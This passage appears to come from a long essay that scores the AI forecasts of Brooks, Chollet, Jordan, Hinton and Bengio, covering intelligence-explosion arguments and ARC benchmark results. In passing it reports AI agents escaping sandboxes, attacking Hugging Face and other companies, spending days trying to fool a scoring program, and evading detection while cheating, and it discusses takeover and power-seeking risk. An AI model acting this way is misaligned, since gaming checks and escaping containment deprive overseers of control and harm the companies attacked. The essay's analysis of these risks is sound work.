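Software that reasons and writes has fewer of these obstacles, because a company can copy it onto existing machines at almost no cost. Brooks acknowledges this but thinks businesses will still change slowly. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening the cycle, he replied that people always think their own time is different. That is a sensible starting point, but there is already evidence against it. Coding agents became reliable enough for daily use in November 2025, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's measured model research and development. Anthropic makes the tool, so it was bound to adopt it unusually fast, but nine months is still much less than twenty years.

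Brooks's list barely mentions such software and has no entry for writing code, proving theorems or answering exam questions, so it cannot show how well he predicts this kind of software. However, he wrote in 2018 that progress would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time", meaning separate programs for separate tasks. By 2023, one chatbot could translate, write essays and program.

His other remarks suggest that he repeatedly underestimated progress. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), Brooks wrote that he now expected progress in all three of his fields to be even slower than he had thought in 2018. ChatGPT appeared eleven months later. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his warning that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". Models that reason at length and agents that write software followed over the next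 two years, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

He did better when he wrote about jobs. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his view from January 2025 that the world was "not on the verge" of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists with AI programs. Nearly two years later, companies are still hiring programmers, and people still set the research agenda. So even with software, Brooks judged deployment better than capability. He was wrong to treat slow deployment as a sign that the capabilities were far away. An AI system can be dangerous before it is widely used, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

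In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions for the years to 2036. One was that companies would have to surround language models with mechanisms to keep them "boxed in". He said that nobody had yet invented most of these mechanisms and that the "arms races" would be over them. He was thinking mainly of things that models make up, such as the false citations that lawyers had submitted to courts. Sixteen months later OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, and LeCun blamed the people who had built the sandbox.

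## François Chollet and Michael Jordan against the idea of superintelligence

Brooks argued mainly about dates, but François Chollet and Michael Jordan went further and argued that superintelligence itself was a misguided idea. Chollet, a Google engineer who had created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, published an essay in November 2017 called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He later softened "impossibility" to "implausibility". In the spring of 2018, Jordan, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, argued in "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" that imitating people was the wrong goal.

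### Chollet's premises

Chollet was arguing against a scenario in which people build a "seed AI" slightly better than themselves at solving problems. That AI designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and machines soon far surpass people. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes his essay passage by passage.

Chollet denied that intelligence can be general. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. He also argued that every known intelligence fits a particular body and setting. A human brain is built for a body with hands that grab and a mouth that sucks, so a newborn's brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt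 does little if the other machines stay the same.

Chollet also thought that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, computers and institutions. His examples were children who grow up in the wild, who never learn to speak, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would never have learned to read. If brains mattered most, he wrote, people with extremely high IQs would take over the world, and they don't. He expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI "over centuries", and thought that one such AI could no more build its successor than one person could build an AI alone.

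Finally, he pointed out that many systems already improve themselves without exploding. Factory robots help to make better factory robots, and investors use their profits to invest more. He expected such systems to progress at a steady or slowing rate, because obstacles grow along with the effort. His main example was science, which uses its own discoveries to make new ones. He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. Researchers had to train for longer and specialise more narrowly as knowledge grew.

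### The replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and coined the term "seed AI", wrote its reply. He accepted the theorem but thought it irrelevant, because it gives equal weight to worlds with no patterns at all. Three coin flips have eight possible sequences. If all eight are equally likely, every rule for predicting the third flip from the first two will be right half the time. But in a world where some coins are biased, a rule can use earlier flips to predict better than chance. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of another head after *M* heads and *N* tails is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), or about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule works for a coin with any bias and loses very little accuracy if the coin is fair. People are more general still, because they also notice when heads and tails alternate.

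The weakest part of Chollet's essay was its use of the "no free lunch" theorem. One mind can be far more general than another in the actual world even if neither could cope with every imaginable world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same objection on his blog, where he called the theorem trivial.

Yudkowsky answered the point about geniuses by arguing that all humans have nearly the same brain, so differences among them cannot show what a very different mind could do. Humans have built rockets, which even the smartest chimpanzee has never done. On culture, he cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed what human players had learned over centuries. This is a good counterexample to the idea that a machine must inherit a culture to excel. But Go, unlike most scientific research, has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can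 practise against itself as often as needed.

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed less about science. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that scientific progress had not sped up in recent decades, though he blamed bureaucracy rather than the difficulty of the work. He also noted that the world economy has grown exponentially for centuries despite many bottlenecks, which contradicts Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially.

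Boaz Barak (2017), a theoretical computer scientist, took a position between them in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He agreed that intelligence alone seldom gives anyone great influence, and he disliked talk of machines as a new species. But he thought science was accelerating because scientists use its results as tools, as when quantum physics helps engineers build better computers. He expected the acceleration to continue without a single machine redesigning itself, and he still saw "a nontrivial chance" of a technology that could destroy humanity.

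The dispute depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose the first generation of a new kind of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation also takes twice as much work as the one before, a new one will arrive every 12 months. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, the next will take 9 months, the one after that 6.75, and so on. Any number of generations would then fit into 48 months, unless something else, such as chips, ran short. If each takes three times as much work, the waits will lengthen to 18 months and then 27. Chollet's examples show that self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion, but they cannot show which of these cases applies to AI.

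### AI at work on AI

Chollet wrote in 2017 that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky found this startling. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might be 50 times faster rather than 1,000, because they would still have to wait for experiments to run.

AI companies have bet that researchers' time is a bottleneck. Booth (2026) reports in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate AI research. Their agents already write much of the companies' code, and Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured model research and development in August.

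If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Automating half the work would double the speed, and automating 90% would multiply it by ten. The work people still do therefore limits the speed-up, as Chollet's argument about bottlenecks implies. But this calculation assumes a fixed amount of work. Companies can also run thousands of agents on experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, so the true gain could be larger. It could also be smaller, since AI may not have instantly done the work it "led", and people have to check the results.

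Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. Chollet wrote that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920, which was a reasonable view in 2017. The wave of problems solved in 2026 shows that AI can speed up a science that had seemed to advance at a steady rate, though this is not AI improving itself.

This is faster than the steady progress Chollet described, but it isn't yet an explosion. People still choose what the laboratories work on, and Benaich's review found no AI that keeps improving itself without human involvement. Chollet also predicted that future AIs would join civilisation and help it build better AIs. That fairly describes a laboratory where people and agents work together, but his account will be wrong if the agents become able to do the work without people.

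Informed people disagree about how soon that might happen. Mowshowitz writes that many of them reconsidered their timelines in November after a report from METR. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, while Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Both estimates are too high to call an intelligence explosion "impossible", and even at 20% it is a stretch to call it "implausible".

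Chollet's emphasis on how machines learn has held up better. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work, because today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job. Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030.

### The ARC puzzles

In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs a particular task. To measure this, he published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

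In one of the public puzzles, the first grid is 3×3 and the second is 9×9. The large grid consists of nine blocks, one for each cell of the small grid. If a cell is coloured, its block contains a copy of the entire small grid; otherwise the block is empty. Most people work out the rule quickly, although they have probably never seen it before.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one of the 2019 puzzles. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs competitions and has published two harder versions of the test. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same kind of grid but needs several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games, one of which is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games have no instructions, so players have to discover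 what the controls do and what counts as winning.

The table combines results from the foundation's paper *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Competition entries run offline with limited computing power, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the companies' models. Where there are two scores for ARC-AGI-3, the first is from a standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes. The second is from a setup in which software from the model's maker also saves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

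| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | | |
| 2024 | Best competition score | 53.5% | | |
| 2025 | Competition winner | | 24.0% | |
| March 2026 | Leading companies' models | | | below 1% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% / 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% / 97.7% |
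| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% / 100% |
| December 2026 | Competition winners | | 91.3% | 72.6% |

The first test supports Chollet's claim about method. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024 but still did badly on ARC-AGI-1, and in March 2026 the newest ones still did badly when they had to answer without reasoning first. He was right that more data and larger networks would not be enough. Models also needed time to work through a problem, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first to show the effect of this on the puzzles, in late 2024.

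In 2024 Chollet also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He thought the industry was spending too much of its effort on language models. Within months, OpenAI had used language models to build the first systems that made real progress on his test. His claim therefore looks unlikely, though it can't be disproved, because nobody can know what researchers would have found without the enthusiasm for language models.

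Models took about five years to beat ARC-AGI-1, some 16 months to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months to beat ARC-AGI-3, if the more generous setup counts. Chollet's tests thus give some evidence of the acceleration he doubted, though there are only three, and companies gave far more attention to the later ones.

Some of the progress may also come from practice. The foundation thinks companies' models were trained on many similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. The model still wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC. This makes the scores on the first two tests weaker evidence of general reasoning.

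Practice is less likely to explain the ARC-AGI-3 results, because the foundation designed each game to differ from the others and from existing video games. The benchmark also counts how many moves a player makes. About 500 members of the public played the games to set a human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the more generous setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer moves than machines even after machines learned to win, but this forecast proved wrong after about six months.

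The gap between the two setups leaves some doubt about what the test measures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the standard setup made GPT-5.6 look much worse than it was, because the model lost its earlier reasoning after each move. The complaint is reasonable, since people playing the games can remember what they were thinking. The foundation replies that a future AGI should be able to succeed using only its own notes, and now publishes both scores.

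Chollet has never treated a solved ARC test as proof of human-level AI. Willison quotes him as saying in 2025 that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest possible test of the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's success, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Short games with fixed rules cover only a little of what people can do.

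Still, the expectations of Chollet and his colleagues have changed a great deal. In 2017 he wrote that civilisation would develop superhuman AI over centuries. The foundation's paper of April 2026, for which he designed the test, says that agents will transform software engineering "and eventually most of the economy", but that machines able to make fundamental innovations are "still well outside our reach". The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. It is also considering how to test for recursive self-improvement, which Chollet argued in his essay would never run away.

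### Jordan's other revolution

Jordan's essay began with an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. The scan showed white spots around the baby's heart, which a geneticist took as a sign of a one-in-twenty risk of Down syndrome. Jordan found that the figure came from an earlier study that used a lower-resolution machine, and he concluded that the newer machine was probably showing random noise as white spots. Other parents were presumably getting the same false alarm, and some would choose a follow-up test that carried a small risk of killing a healthy baby.

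The error in this story came from a system in which data passed from one place to another and nobody checked whether it still applied; no intelligent machine was involved. Jordan thought that such systems, which combine data, people and markets on a huge scale, needed a new branch of engineering, as buildings and chemical plants once had. He thought "human-imitative AI", his name for the attempt to match human intelligence, was neither sufficient nor necessary for solving these problems. Wright (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, drew the attention of American computing researchers to the essay that May. Grosz (2019), in a published comment titled *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article*, agreed that many people had failed to separate the basic understanding of intelligence from engineering.

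Most of this is a view about what deserves attention, so later events can't prove it right or wrong. But Jordan's essay also claimed that the field was very far from imitating human intelligence, and it listed unsolved problems such as getting language programs to reason and machines to pursue long-term goals. Language models now reason well enough to prove major theorems, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a scoring program. The list was accurate in 2018, but "very far" has aged badly for both problems.

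He also expected self-driving transport to look more like air traffic control than like today's roads full of separate drivers. So far he has been wrong, because each Waymo taxi mostly finds its own way among human drivers. But the San Francisco power cut illustrates his broader point. Each car could cope with dark junctions on its own, but together the cars overwhelmed the remote staff.

### "A science-fiction term"

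Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term", though not absurd. He did not mind people discussing it occasionally, but he objected that it had become the main way of talking about AI, which he thought was bad for technology, for young people and for whole countries. This is his 2018 argument, made more angrily, and it is still mainly about priorities.

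Jordan was harsher about the people who disagreed with him. Asked whether young researchers shared the fears of the employee who had resigned from Anthropic in September, he said researchers did not. He called the worried young people at AI companies naive, and said many of them came from the humanities and weren't really engineers. This is wrong as a description of everyone who worries. Many of the machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey thought Russell's argument pointed at an important problem. Jordan himself made an exception for Yoshua Bengio, who he said was doing practical work on safety.

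Jordan's comments on the break-in at Hugging Face mix a good point with a bad one. He blamed poor engineering, and said that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad they could get. Engineers do test things to destruction, but only where nobody will get hurt, and OpenAI failed to do that. He also said that the company had encouraged its agents to behave this way, which goes too far for the same reason as LeCun's claim that the agents did what they were asked. He summarized the alarm as a claim that the agents had become self-aware and wanted to destroy humans, but the METR investigators did not find that, and Russell had not warned about it.

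Jordan also rejected an argument he attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, in which people reproduce the brain in silicon, make many copies and combine what the copies learn. He said no step was credible. The first step is open to doubt, because nobody fully understands the brain. But companies already run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and copying works just as well for a machine that doesn't resemble a brain.

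Jordan made one business forecast that may eventually be testable. He was "almost certain" that companies would see Chinese models with downloadable weights as a practical alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought the shift could threaten both firms' survival. He gave no date, and the collapse of both companies would not show that superintelligence is impossible, since other laboratories could continue the work.

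Studying large systems and worrying about powerful AI are also less clearly alternatives than they were in 2018. Hundreds of agents acted together in the July break-in. Understanding how such a group behaves means studying incentives and interactions, as Jordan has recommended for years, and people who fear superintelligence need that research as much as he does.

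## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, began to warn soon after ChatGPT's release that AI might destroy humanity. Ng, LeCun and Jordan still thought that fears of superintelligence were overblown. Between 2015 and 2018, Hinton and Bengio had both said that advanced AI was a long way off. But neither had been as dismissive as Ng, and Hinton had doubted even then that people could control it.

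### Hinton's date of 2070

In 2015 Hinton, who then worked for Google, gave the main talk at a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London. Afterwards a reporter heard him tell Nick Bostrom that he did not expect AI for decades. "No sooner than 2070," he said, according to *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom that is better known as "The Doomsday Invention".

Hinton evidently meant human-level AI, and his forecast was bolder than it sounds because it ruled out every earlier year. The average forecast in the 2016 survey gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061, which would make Hinton more likely wrong than right.

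Hinton was pessimistic despite the late date. He told Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The reporter asked whether people could control an AI, and Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said babies can control their mothers because of biological hardwiring, but less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

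Hinton still uses this argument. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. So over eleven years he has hardly changed his view of control, despite greatly changing his view of the date.

Hinton's 2015 remarks also illustrate the flaw in Etzioni's survey, which Hinton answered in 2016. The answers were anonymous, but Etzioni would have counted anyone who held the view Hinton expressed in 2015 among the experts who saw no threat.

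### Bengio on mice and paragraphs

Of the researchers Popular Science questioned in early 2015, Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had the most to say. He talked more about how poor AI programs were than about dates. The magazine highlighted his remark that researchers "would be baffled" if they could soon build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse, and were "far even from that".

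A year later Bengio told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that some people were "grossly overestimating" progress in AI. He used to think "artificial stupidity" would be a better name for the field. He did not expect AI to improve itself out of control, because machine learning was a slow process of gathering information from millions of examples. But when Knight suggested it was still important to think about the eventual consequences, Bengio answered, "Absolutely." He was more worried about bad military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over.

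Bengio also said in January 2016 that he would consider a machine to understand language when people could give it a paragraph, ask any question about it and get a reasonable answer, as they would from a person. He said researchers were "still far from that". Less than seven years later, ChatGPT could do it most of the time.

In the 2016 discussion *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, one commenter distinguished between the sceptics, writing that Ng thought it useless to predict more than five years ahead, while LeCun and Bengio thought advanced AI was far off but approved of people working on long-term safety.

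Bengio made his most dismissive statement in 2018, in an interview with Ford in *Architects of Intelligence*. Asked about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, he said, "I'm not concerned about these things." He thought their scenarios were incompatible with how people built AI, called them science fiction, and suspected that they distracted from urgent problems such as autonomous weapons. But he also said it was fine for some people to study the question, and that things might be different in a few decades. He refused to guess a date for human-level AI "because we have no clue", and said only, correctly, that it would not come in the next few years.

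Some of his other remarks in that interview should have made him less sure that the danger was remote, because they showed that he and others in his field kept underestimating progress. He said that nobody in the field had really expected the recent successes in speech, vision, translation and Go. In 2013 he would have said that a program could not write captions for pictures within a year, but his own group's program began doing so in 2014. Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the same mistake, according to The New Yorker. He predicted in October 2014 that describing an image would take at least twenty more years of research, and Google announced a program that did it a month later.

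Bengio also doubted that a computer could easily learn what words mean by reading text. He thought it would need to connect sentences to pictures, videos or real objects. People still dispute how much language models understand, but the models learned to answer questions mostly from text, which he had not expected.

### "Stop training radiologists"

In 2016 Hinton made a forecast that erred in the opposite direction. He said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. His reason, quoted in The New Republic, was that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Gans, who was there, recalls Hinton's extraordinary confidence. Bengio was on stage with Hinton, and nobody objected.

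Ten years later, radiologists are in demand, although the argument seemed compelling at the time because they look at images and deep learning had just become very good at images. Their average pay in the United States was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). *Addressing Radiology’s Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a continuing shortage of radiologists as the number of scans grows. Siddiqui has ties to an AI company and wants radiologists to help create AI models, but the high pay also suggests a shortage. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. They operate the scanners, so the figure is evidence of demand for scans but not directly for radiologists.

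Hospitals do use the technology. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes programs that find abnormalities, measure tumours and pick out urgent scans, and some that write a preliminary interpretation. Wu thinks people still need training because they can safely hand over a task only if they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

Whether AI now reads scans better than radiologists depends on the type of scan and the radiologist's skill, so that part of the forecast is hard to score. If "completely obvious" means 95%, and AI was not generally better by 2021, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90. The advice to stop training was clearly bad. If hospitals had followed it and 3% of radiologists had left the profession each year, the number of radiologists would have fallen by about a quarter in the ten years after the last trainees qualified. Hospitals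 could not have reversed this quickly, because training takes years. The New Republic's writer was a college student when Hinton spoke, and was still only in the second year of specialist training when Hinton won the Nobel Prize in physics in October 2024.

Hinton admits he was wrong but has given several explanations. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he told the New York Times he had focused too narrowly on image analysis, and had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing. In July 2025 he said he had been off "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative medicine is, and added that he did not mean exactly three (Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025)). A factor of exactly three would move the deadline from 2021 to 2031.

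When Hinton discussed the forecast again in June 2026, in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he also blamed the elasticity of health care, meaning that people use more of it when it becomes easier to provide. If AI lets each radiologist read twice as many scans and doctors order twice as many, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. This explanation suggests that the forecast was wrong about more than timing. If medicine is slow to change, radiologists' jobs will disappear later than Hinton thought, but if demand keeps growing, they may not disappear at all.

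### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023. That October, Ng accused big technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to keep out competitors, and Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could "speak freely about the existential threat". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports the exchange.

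According to MIT Sloan, Hinton said at a conference that May that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the human brain, but chatbots made him doubt it. In an interview that Hogg (2023) describes, he said the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the biggest chatbots have only about 1 trillion. Yet a chatbot can answer questions on far more subjects than any one person, so its way of learning may store more knowledge in each connection.

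His main argument is that digital copies of a neural network can share what they learn. The network stores its knowledge as numbers, one for the strength of each connection. Engineers can make a thousand identical copies and train each one on different text. Training calculates how each copy's numbers should change. The engineers average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so each copy learns from all the text. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to put what they know into words.

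In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio credits Hinton with the argument that speech is a slow way to pass on knowledge, and puts the rate of spoken language at 39 bits per second. A network with a trillion connections, at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. Sending them would take about 13,000 years at the speed of speech, but under three minutes over a link that carries 100 billion bits per second. This comparison exaggerates the network's advantage, since a sentence can sum up years of experience and many of the network's bits add little. But even if only one bit in a thousand mattered, sending those bits at the speed of speech would take about 13 years.

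None of this was new in 2023. Hinton knew that engineers had trained copies of a network together for years, but he had not known how capable the resulting systems would become. The argument also does not cover what a machine will try to do, so for that Hinton relies on instrumental goals, as Bostrom and Russell did. In the July 2025 interview that Digital Watch published, he said that agents would work out for themselves that power and survival help with their goals, and would seek both for that reason rather than from instinct.

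In 2015, Hinton thought 2070 was the earliest possible date for superintelligence. By April 2025, according to PPC Land, he expected it in 4 to 19 years, which means between 2029 and 2044. He also put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within twenty years at about 20%, but said that such numbers were "all just gut feelings".

### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio at first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but over the next month or two he grew increasingly impressed. He wrote in 2023 that the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected at all, and that ChatGPT usually at least appeared to reason. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had published papers arguing that neural networks lacked some ingredient for deliberate reasoning, and had spent over two years on a method that might supply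 it. If scale alone was closing the gap, human-level AI could be much closer than he had thought. He moved his estimate from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio then read more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also realised that someone could turn a harmless language model to a malicious purpose with a little extra training, at almost no cost. Programmers had already shown that a chatbot could become an agent that pursues goals on the internet. He thought this could lead to catastrophe within a few years, through carelessness, malice or loss of control.

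Bengio changed his mind gradually. In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, and that September he took Russell's worries seriously in the Facebook debate with LeCun. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. He still thought that the danger was far off and that AI research was good for the world on the whole.

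### Why he had set the danger aside

Bengio has explained his earlier attitude in unusual detail. Some of his reasons were ordinary scientific judgements. The programs in his laboratory worked so poorly that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he expected society to enjoy many benefits from AI long before it became dangerous. He also assumed that human-level AI was so far away that it would work quite differently from existing programs, which made it hard to design safety measures in advance. This resembles Ng's argument about Mars. Bengio no longer had this reason to wait once he gave up his assumptions about when human-level AI would arrive and how it would work.

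Bengio's other reasons were personal. He wrote in 2023 that people want to think of themselves as good, and that it is painful to consider that their work may be destructive. He told Time it was like learning you had been building a bomb. He was harder on himself in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026), where he wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing whatever allowed him to continue the work he loved. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time.

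People's accounts of changing their minds can improve with hindsight, but Bengio's old interviews broadly support his. In 2018 he called the danger science fiction and left the subject to others. The interviews don't show that he then thought human-level AI might be centuries away, because he declined to give any date, and they can't confirm his motives. Hinton, by contrast, said in 2015 that he suspected AI would do harm but continued anyway because discovery was "too sweet".

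### Where they stand in late 2026

Hinton now puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said this figure had no scientific basis and that "all of his predictions have been wrong". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

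Huang has a point about the radiologists and about the figure, since Hinton had called such numbers gut feelings. The comparison with a bus assumes the 10% is right. But it is unfair to say that all of Hinton's predictions failed. He was one of the few researchers who kept working on neural networks when they were out of fashion, and Nvidia now earns most of its money from chips that run them.

On 13 October Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter. Constantin reports that it proposed a global organisation to write rules for containing models with hacking skills and to track escapes. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the signatories want breaches made public. People can agree with these proposals without believing that AI will cause human extinction. LeCun still calls an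 AI takeover science fiction, but he blames this year's incidents on leaky sandboxes, a problem that sandbox standards would address.

In November Hinton conceded that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. Field's report shows that Paul Christiano, after Hinton had handed him the microphone, gave the warning of takeover within three years that some headlines connected with Hinton. Hinton told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that AI was close to developing its own successors without human help (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026). He wants companies to slow down, and said that people might have been better off never developing AI (TechRadar, *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it*).

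Bengio has become more of a campaigner. In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed safeguards like those for nuclear weapons (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). The next day Canada and Germany gave 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build trustworthy AI. A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told diplomats that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had tried to avoid detection.

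On 8 October Bengio urged researchers who care most about safety to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that people inside have information and resources that outsiders lack. This is the main weakness of his advice, because if the most cautious people resign, less cautious people will make the decisions. He also has a stake, since he told readers that LawZero and similar groups needed "people like you". He was still warning of danger on 24 November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. CBS introduced him as the most cited scientist alive, but that is little evidence of his skill as a forecaster.

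### Does changing one's mind count as evidence?

A change of mind doesn't show that the new view is right. Hinton was confident in his forecasts about 2070 and about radiologists, and he has abandoned both. Journalists also give more attention to people who become alarmed than to people who quietly become less worried.

Counting the researchers who changed their minds doesn't help much either. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI is as dangerous as Hinton says, and thinks a leading researcher has a 40% chance of becoming alarmed if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. Hinton's and Bengio's alarm then raises the estimate from 10% to about 31%, but counting LeCun and Ng, who were not alarmed, lowers it to 20%. Hinton and Bengio also didn't change their minds independently. They are old colleagues who reacted to the same chatbot, and Bengio credits Hinton with part of his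 argument. If Bengio's change of mind adds no evidence beyond Hinton's, the estimate falls to about 11%.

Their change of mind shows that they are sincere. Ng's theory that companies spread fear for profit can't explain why Hinton left Google to give his warning. But Hinton was in his mid-seventies by then, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. Bengio's admission of motivated reasoning is a reason to examine his present views too, because he now runs an organisation that depends on people taking the danger seriously. He himself wrote in 2023 that biases were probably still affecting his thinking.

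The reasons people gave are more informative than how many changed their minds. Bengio had been calm because machines were incompetent, human-level AI was distant and its methods were unknown. He had also described what understanding a paragraph would look like. When a program came close to doing it, using methods he had helped to invent, he had to revise his view or find a new reason for it. LeCun's confidence depended instead on the claims that language models are a dead end and that people will build in safeguards. Both could still be true after fluent chatbots appeared, so it was not unreasonable for him to stay calm in 2023. This year's break-ins are a harder test of his position because they bear directly on the safeguards. Ng has shortened his timeline from centuries to decades but has not become worried about extinction.

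Bengio's new view has held up fairly well since 2023. He warned that people would turn chatbots into agents and might lose control of them within a few years, through carelessness or for other reasons. Agents have since escaped from badly built test environments and attacked real companies, though without the catastrophic results he feared. His forecast that human-level AI will arrive between 2028 and 2043 is harder to satisfy than Hinton's old "no sooner than 2070", because it would be wrong if human-level AI arrived either before or after that range. The forecast will hold if Dwarkesh Patel is right about 2030, but if human-level AI arrives next year, even Bengio's revised forecast will have been too slow.

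## Researchers of the same years who expected faster progress

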